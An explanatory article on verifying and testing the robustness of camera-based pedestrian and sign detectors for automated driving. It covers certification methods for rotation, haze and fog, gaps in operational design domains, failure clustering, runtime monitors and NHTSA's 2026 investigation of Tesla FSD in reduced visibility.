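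A brightness shift of up to 100 grey levels either way has about 200 critical values. Rotation by up to 2 degrees apparently has 95,496 critical angles for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, although the work's introduction gives that figure for pictures of 299 by 299, which need up to 225,552. The method doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so Pei and colleagues could also check commercial recognition services. Checking all rotations of one picture took about 12 minutes for VGG-19, a large image classifier.

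Testing combined changes takes much more computing, because the numbers of pictures multiply. Rotation and brightness together would give about 19 million pictures, which VGG-19 would take about 31 hours to process.

Uniform haze suits this method well. Suppose the haze has grey level 220. As ε rises from 0 to 1, a pixel that starts at level 60 rises to 220 in 160 whole-number steps, and every other pixel that starts at level 60 changes at the same moments. Adding up the steps for all 256 starting levels gives 24,940, so the haze can produce at most 24,941 different versions of a picture of any size. At 100 pictures per second, a detector of any design could process them all in about four minutes.

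Depth removes this advantage because pixels with the same starting level can show objects at different distances, and so change at different moments. If each of the 6.2 million values in the car camera's image passes through 100 steps, there could be 620 million different pictures. Checking them all would take more than two months for one recording.

The rotation counts also depend on the program moving each pixel to the nearest whole position. The tilt mapping for the car camera averages neighbouring pixel values instead, which produces many more distinct pictures.

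### The transformation as extra layers

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that it is impossible to test every value of a continuous parameter. A network that passes at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees could still fail at an angle in between. VeriVis avoids this problem only because its mapping rounds to whole pixels, which makes a complete list possible.

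Their method, Semantify-NN, places the transformation in front of the network as additional layers. For haze, one layer would be enough. It would receive the single number ε and compute x + ε(C − x), which is the haze formula in another order. The combined network has one input instead of thousands, and existing tools for norm balls can analyse it, because a norm ball around a single number is just an interval. The guarantee for a picture x with predicted class c is

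f_c(g(x, ε)) − f_j(g(x, ε)) > 0 for every class j ≠ c and every |ε| ≤ δ,

where g is the transformation, f gives the class scores, and δ is the certified range. Mohapatra and colleagues wrote such layers for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation. Their certified ranges were 100 to 1,000 times larger than those from the same tools applied to a norm ball around the pixels. Splitting the range into smaller intervals and proving each one separately increased them by another 100 to 300%.

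### Straight lines around each pixel

A pixel's value rises and falls in a complicated way as the image rotates, so newer methods bound it above and below with straight lines. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) does this for each pixel over a short interval of angles.

1. Compute the pixel's value at a few angles, and fit one line below these values and one above.
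2. Calculate an upper limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and each line can change with the angle.
3. Use this limit to move the lines far enough apart that the value can't cross them between the computed angles.

The result is a pair of bounds that hold for every angle θ in the interval:

Aθ + B ≤ pixel value at θ ≤ A'θ + B'.

A verifier then calculates, over all pictures within these bounds, the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class's lowest score is higher than the highest score of every other class, the network is right at every angle in the interval.

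The bounds also include pictures that no rotation can produce, so a failed proof doesn't mean the network fails. Shorter intervals reduce the problem. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, Cohen and colleagues proved robustness for 86% of the pictures with intervals of 6 degrees and 98% with intervals of 1 degree. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel more precisely by fitting several joined lines to it. That method reached 91% with 6-degree intervals but took 28 seconds per picture, while the simpler lines with 1-degree intervals took 0.4 seconds.

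The same approach would work for fog with depth. As the scattering coefficient rises and visibility falls from 200 m to 100 m, the grey level of the pedestrian's coat at 50 m follows a gentle curve. A straight line between the end points is off by at most about 4 grey levels. Dividing the range into four intervals, each with its own line, reduces the maximum error to about 0.3.

### Certificates from random votes

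Random smoothing gives a statistical guarantee, and it applies to a modified system. This system runs the network on many randomly altered copies of its input and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose the alterations are small extra tilts drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the correct answer with probability p, which is above one half. The voting system's answer then stays the same for every camera tilt θ with

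|θ| < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, measured in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the bell curve lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 degrees, the guarantee covers tilts of up to 1.16 degrees, slightly more than the car camera's limit of one degree.

The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. For example, 300 correct answers out of 300 support p ≥ 0.99 with 95% confidence. The formula also assumes that a tilt of θ followed by a random tilt is the same as one tilt by the sum of the two angles. This is only approximately true for images made of pixels, so a sound certificate must allow for the error. Fog fits this assumption better, because adding fog with coefficient β₁ and then fog with β₂ gives fog with β₁ + β₂, even when the effect of the fog varies with depth. However, the random amounts of fog then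 have to come from a distribution without negative values.

A car relying on this guarantee would have to run the voting system while driving. With 300 copies per picture and 30 pictures a second, it would have to run the network 9,000 times every second.

Between 2022 and 2024, Hanjiang Hu and colleagues developed smoothing certificates for camera motion. Durand and colleagues point out that these certificates need a point cloud of the scene, meaning the three-dimensional positions of its visible points. Cohen and colleagues, who work on runway detection for aircraft, rejected smoothing because they need guarantees that don't depend on chance.

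### What researchers can prove in 2026

Durand and colleagues extended the straight-line method to camera movements, using the geometry of a camera in front of a flat object. Their proofs for changes in the camera's position require a flat scene, but those for rotations also apply to scenes with depth.

| Pictures | Change | Share proved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels | Rotation, −30 to 30 degrees | 98% | Cohen and colleagues |
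| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), 32 by 32 | Rotation, −10 to 10 degrees | 65% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Larger photographs (TinyImageNet), 64 by 64 | Rotation, −5 to 5 degrees | 18% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Handwritten digits | Camera pitch, 0 to 5 degrees | 5% | Durand and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Camera pitch, 0 to 5 degrees | 10% | Durand and colleagues |
| German traffic signs | Any turn up to 5 degrees or shift up to 1 m | 0% | Durand and colleagues |
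| Runways from the air, 32 by 32 | Camera shift up to 10 cm | 16% | Durand and colleagues |
| Runways from the air, 32 by 32 | Camera turn up to 1 degree | 1% | Durand and colleagues |

Cohen and colleagues' networks correctly classified 98% of the unaltered digits, 74% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 59% of the TinyImageNet pictures. The proofs covered every digit that the network recognised, but less than a third of the recognised TinyImageNet pictures. Judging by the published layer sizes, the digit network has about 9,600 artificial neurons and the CIFAR-10 network about 45,000. The TinyImageNet proofs also needed intervals of only 0.02 degrees.

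Special training can make proofs easier, but it can lower accuracy. Cohen and colleagues also tested a TinyImageNet network trained for such proofs. It recognised only 26% of the pictures, and they could complete the proof for half of those.

The angles for digits and CIFAR-10 depend on an assumed focal length, so they don't transfer directly to a car. For traffic signs, 178 of the queries ran out of time, so they established neither safety nor failure. When the camera turns, the program fills the missing strip of the picture with black, which accounts for part of the difficulty. For CIFAR-10 and sideways turns of up to 2.5 degrees, filling the strip with a mirror image instead raised the share proved from 34% to 42%.

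All these pictures are far smaller than those from a car camera. If the example camera's picture were 32 pixels wide, a pedestrian 50 m away would be just under one pixel tall.

Methods that work on full-size networks currently give up part of the guarantee. In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) search a range of geometric changes for the network's worst result. They applied the method to large networks for ordinary photographs and for video. They acknowledge that the search may miss the worst result and so could wrongly report that the network is robust.

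Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a complete landing system in which a modern detector finds the corners of a runway and a second program computes the aircraft's position from them. They varied camera roll by up to 30 degrees either way, alone and together with contrast. Their search repeatedly divides the range of parameters and concentrates on the parts that could contain the largest error. It ruled out more than 80% of the range within ten rounds. An attack that followed the direction of increasing error did worse than random sampling.

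In theory, the search finds the worst case if it runs forever, provided the detector keeps choosing the same candidate as the runway and small turns never make the computed position jump. Real failures may violate these conditions. The study offers a better way to look for failures, but a search that stops after ten rounds doesn't prove that there are none.

### From a proved range to real fog

A proof applies only to the mapping as the tester wrote it. If the mapping is faulty, for example because it computes fog from gamma-corrected values, the detector could still fail in real fog of the same visibility, even though the proof is mathematically correct. Testers therefore need to compare the mapping with real recordings, as they do for ordinary tests.

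The mapping for darkness includes random noise, so a proof for one noise pattern doesn't cover the next picture from the same camera. Letting each pixel vary separately within the range of the noise would cover every pattern, but it would surround the curve with a norm ball and make the proof much harder.

A proof also applies only to the recording it started from, so the team needs statistics to extend the result to other pedestrians. If the team proves that the detector works across the whole haze range for each of 3,000 independent recordings, it can be 95% confident that the detector would fail at some strength in that range on fewer than 0.1% of similar recordings. Passing ordinary tests on the same recordings would support this claim only for the haze strengths tested.

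Proving such a claim for all six parameters is not yet feasible. The TinyImageNet proofs divided one parameter into 500 intervals, and dividing all six as finely would give about 10¹⁶ combinations. Most of the proofs also concern classifiers, which choose one label for a picture. A detector must find an unknown number of objects and place a box around each. Cohen and colleagues name detection as their next step.

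For the car camera, the most practical option is to test every distinct picture for a small part of the problem. The team could crop each recording around a pedestrian at 50 m, treat the whole crop as being at that distance, and run the detector on every distinct haze picture, of which there are at most 24,941 per crop. At 100 pictures per second, 3,000 recordings would take up to nearly nine days. This would reveal any failure between the five visibility levels, at least for haze without added noise. For whole scenes with depth, noise and blur, the team has to rely on closely spaced tests.

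## Finding failures that the list of conditions leaves out

The car camera's table doesn't include advertisements, so a detector could do well in all 15,625 cells and still make the car brake for every bus with a life-size photograph of a person on its side.

### The domain that a network has learned

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), argue that we should expect such gaps, because people write the ODD in terms such as fog, junctions and cyclists, but the inputs that a network handles correctly need not follow those categories. In their example, the detector YOLOv5 found a bus in a photograph of street art on a building.

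Lists of conditions work well for ordinary machinery. If a component is built for a stated temperature range, a simple sensor can detect when the machine has left that range. A human operator also understands the conditions much as the designers did, and can step in. Ryan and McDermid think that a system built on machine learning has neither safeguard. They cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian and lost the information about their path.

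In their view, a tighter operational design domain, more edge cases and more training data will at best fix a few more failures, and may create false confidence. They would still design the network using the list of conditions people wrote, but then test it to find out where it actually works, look for dangerous gaps, and write a refined description for the safety analysis. They would retrain only if a gap is dangerous and the rest of the system can't compensate for it more effectively than retraining would. They are cautious partly because retraining can change which conditions the network handles, and the safety analysis then needs updating too.

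This is a short position paper without experiments, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. The hard part is translating what the network has learned into conditions a safety engineer can use.

High coverage can still give false confidence if the list of conditions is incomplete. Sahu and Carlan measured how well 1,000 test images covered the conditions for their program that marks railway tracks. The images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%. That figure was correct, but it did not account for fog, because the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When Sahu and Carlan added computer-generated fog to every image, the program's overlap score fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

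### Where the next hour of testing should go

Anyone who knows about weather could have read the list and noticed, as Sahu and Carlan did, that fog was missing. Finding that gap didn't require examining a network, which is one argument for having a list that people can read.

There are other reasons to keep a list of conditions written by people. A customer can't state a requirement in terms of artificial neurons. A fleet operator deciding whether to send the cars out can act on "not below 100 m visibility", and so can a driver who has to know when to switch the system off. Ryan and McDermid don't really dispute this, since they keep the human list for design and want to express their findings as a better description of the domain.

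The disagreement is about whether a team with one more hour for testing should try another combination of listed conditions or study the network's failures without regard to the list.

Where the team looks next should depend on where the detector misses real pedestrians. The invented detector misses 1.9% of pedestrians overall. Clear days account for 39% of those misses, and fog, day and night combined, accounts for 24%. Fog and darkness can't explain the misses on clear days. If rain, blur, camera pitch and distance don't explain them either, the team should spend its next hour on those images. The 40% miss rate on foggy nights is still the most alarming figure, but the team already knows about it and needs to fix it or exclude that condition.

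If most of the real misses were in grid cells already marked as difficult, the hour would be better spent working further on the listed conditions.

### Noise and attacks as probes

To look for weaknesses that nobody has identified, Sahu and Carlan attacked their stop-sign recognition program, using a public collection of German traffic signs. The program normally missed 3.3% of stop signs. A standard step-by-step attack, the iterative fast gradient sign method, made it report a stop sign in 25.8% of the attacked images.

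No car will meet these exact patterns on the road by accident, so the 25.8% isn't a failure rate for normal driving. The attack is still useful because the team can look for ordinary things that resemble the patterns. Sahu and Carlan advise checking whether an artificial failure could occur within the ODD before acting on it.

Random noise is easier to interpret. On the railway images, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the overlap score from 57.9% to less than 5%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25 grey levels, which the example camera would produce at roughly 4 lux. The car's ODD extends down to only 10 lux, where the noise is about 14 levels. A team that saw a similar drop in its own detector should test at 14 levels next, because the detector may well start to fail inside the ODD.

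Another method examines neuron activation patterns, which show which of the network's artificial neurons respond to an image. Sahu and Carlan's tool found combinations of neurons that never occurred in the test data, and altered images until those combinations occurred. The stop-sign program missed 98.3% of the signs in the altered images. This method is probably the closest one here to the interrogation that Ryan and McDermid have in mind, but it also illustrates their translation problem. The 98.3% figure doesn't show whether the altered images resemble anything on a road. If the changes made some signs unrecognisable to people too, missing those signs would not be a fault.

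### Sorting failures into groups

Once a team has a few thousand examples of pedestrians that its system missed, it needs to know what they have in common. Several programs now search automatically for groups of similar failures. One of the best known is Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022.

1. A network trained on pictures and their captions converts each test image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists.
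2. The program groups images that are similar in content and on which the tested model makes similar errors.
3. It looks for the phrase whose own list of numbers is closest to the group, such as "person next to a glass door".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew which group the model handled badly. Domino identified the group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%. So a group that Domino finds is worth investigating, but its failure to find one is very weak evidence that none exists.

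Some of the groups will also be due to chance. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians everywhere, and a program examines 1,000 groups of 50 images. About three of those groups will have a miss rate of 10% or more by chance. The team should therefore collect new images that fit a group's description and check whether the detector does badly on those too.

It also helps to know which misses would cause a crash. Sadeghi and colleagues, who searched for detection errors that make a planner fail, began by hiding one vehicle from the planner for an entire simulated drive. If this caused a collision, they repeatedly narrowed the period of hiding to find the shortest one that still did. They then made random changes that restored some of the detections, keeping a change only if the detection score rose and the planner still broke a driving rule. (Starting with small random errors would have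 been hopeless, because they expected the planner to tolerate those.)

They ran this search only for cars, in five driving scenarios. The camera team could apply the first part of it to pedestrians to find how long the detector can lose someone, and at what point in the approach, before the car can no longer stop. The team could then judge which detection gaps are dangerous enough to justify retraining.

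### Inputs unlike the training data

A team will never find every gap before release, so it may add a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs while the system is running. Sahu and Carlan used one based on neuron activation patterns. During development, such a monitor records the patterns that familiar images produce. In use, it flags any image whose pattern is too different from those.

With simulated snow, the stop-sign program missed 32.6% of the signs, but only 7.9% among the images that the monitor let through. The monitor helped much less against the attack, reducing the rate of false stop signs only from 25.8% to about 22.5%. This suggests that a network's internal activity can look quite normal even when someone has deliberately altered the image.

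Even the snow result is hard to judge without knowing how many images the monitor rejected. The program would miss 326 out of 1,000 snowy signs. If the monitor rejected 300 of the images, including 271 of the misses, the miss rate on the rest would be an excellent 7.9%. But if it rejected 900 images and left 8 misses among the other 100, the rate would be almost the same, and the car could hardly ever drive in snow.

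Even a low error rate also produces many false alarms. The example camera takes 108,000 pictures an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would do so 108 times an hour. Ryan and McDermid ask whether a system could tolerate a brief departure from its domain. For example, a team could have the system respond only after 30 flagged pictures in a row, but at 50 km/h the car would travel 14 m in that time.

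### From a failure to a new row in the table

A failure found in the data is much more useful once the team can describe it as an operating parameter. For example, a search through night recordings from Europe might find a group of pedestrians that the system missed in images with faint horizontal stripes.

1. **Describe it.** The stripes come from street lamps. On a 50-hertz electricity supply, some lamps brighten and dim 100 times a second, and the camera chip reads its rows one after another, so some rows receive more light than others. The team then collects new striped images and compares them with similar images without stripes. If the miss rates are 9% and 2%, the description is probably right.
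2. **Reproduce it.** The mapping multiplies the light in each row by 1 + k·sin(2π·100·t), where t is the time in seconds at which the chip reads that row and k is the strength of the stripes. An exposure of 1/30 second covers three and a third cycles of the lamp, which averages out most of the flicker. If the lamp goes completely dark between peaks, k is about 0.08, or 11 grey levels on a mid-grey surface. If adding these stripes to clean images doesn't cause misses, the stripes are a coincidence. Perhaps all the striped recordings came from one badly lit car park.
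3. **Add it to the list.** The new parameter is the strength of the stripes in percent, with limits of 0 to 8. Five levels would increase the grid from 15,625 to 78,125 cells, so the team may prefer to combine the new parameter only with low light.
4. **Retest.** The team runs the new cells and then checks the result on recordings that played no part in the search.

This case is unusually easy to check against reality. The stripes disappear at an exposure of exactly 30 milliseconds, which is three full cycles, so the team can record the same dummy under the same lamp at both exposures and compare the detector's confidence.

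That can also fix the problem without retraining, which is the kind of repair Ryan and McDermid prefer, but the setting has to match the region. On a 60-hertz supply, as in North America, lamps flicker 120 times a second, so 1/30 second covers exactly four cycles. A team that had recorded only in North America would not have seen the stripes until after it sold cars in Europe.

The team won't be able to describe some failures. It can still keep the images in which they occurred and test every new version of the detector on them, but it can't tell an operator what to avoid.

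### Recognising the limits while driving

For conditions on the list, the remaining problem is noticing them when the system is in use. Ünal and colleagues tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They collected ten pictures for each of 232 concepts and, without giving the models special training, asked them to name what each picture showed.

| Model | All 232 concepts | Weather only |
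|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 77% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 32% |

GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. With a plain list of all the concepts, it named the right one in 40% of the pictures. Splitting the task among five "experts" (one for signs, one for weather and so on) and prescribing reasoning steps for each raised this to 73%, but required five queries per picture and about 18 times as much text. Asking the model to reconsider its first answers gave only 36%.

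Ünal and colleagues conclude that 73% is not enough for a sensor on board a car, and suggest using the models to check routes in advance or to prepare compliance reports. Their choice of pictures also made the test easier, because each one showed its concept unambiguously, mostly in daylight. Newer models would probably score higher. The weather figures come from only 120 pictures, so the order of the top three there could be due to chance.

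A better score would solve only part of the problem for the example camera. The camera's limit is a visibility of 100 m, and a correct answer of "fog" doesn't distinguish 80 m from 300 m. The set of pictures also can't show how often a model reports fog on a clear day, because each picture has only one label. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false report can trigger an unnecessary fallback manoeuvre, which is itself a hazard in dense traffic.

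### The investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether this kind of recognition failed in cars already on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. When Tesla began removing radar from the system in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility.

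By March 18, 2026, when the agency closed that evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, fog and dust, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

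Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA's engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency believes crashes may be under-reported, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

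Any sensible list of conditions would include glare, fog and dust, so these crashes are a weak reason to spend less time on the list. They do support Ryan and McDermid's point that a monitor has to detect the conditions in which this particular system fails. A monitor that uses the same cameras as the detector can fail when the detector does.

In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of July 2, 2026, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which Tesla's FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with severity given in terms such as visibility range or fog density. It also asks which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training and test data for the monitor that detects such conditions. Another question is about Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".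 If a manufacturer defined its operational design domain (ODD) that way, the ODD would have no limits for a monitor to check.

Several questions in the letter are about how long the system takes to recognise a condition, alert the driver and disengage, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If an inattentive driver of the example car takes five seconds to start braking at 50 km/h, the car travels 69 m before braking starts and another 24 m before it stops. The alert would have to come 93 m before the pedestrian, but the detector only has to find pedestrians at 50 m. The monitor therefore has to react to the fog well before anyone appears in it, and the car should slow down without waiting for the driver.

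Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated August 6, postponed eight of the 24 answers to September 23, including those on the individual crashes and on Tesla's own tests. The answers about detection distances in fog were still due on August 12. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, but no recall or end to the investigation had been reported by early December 2026.
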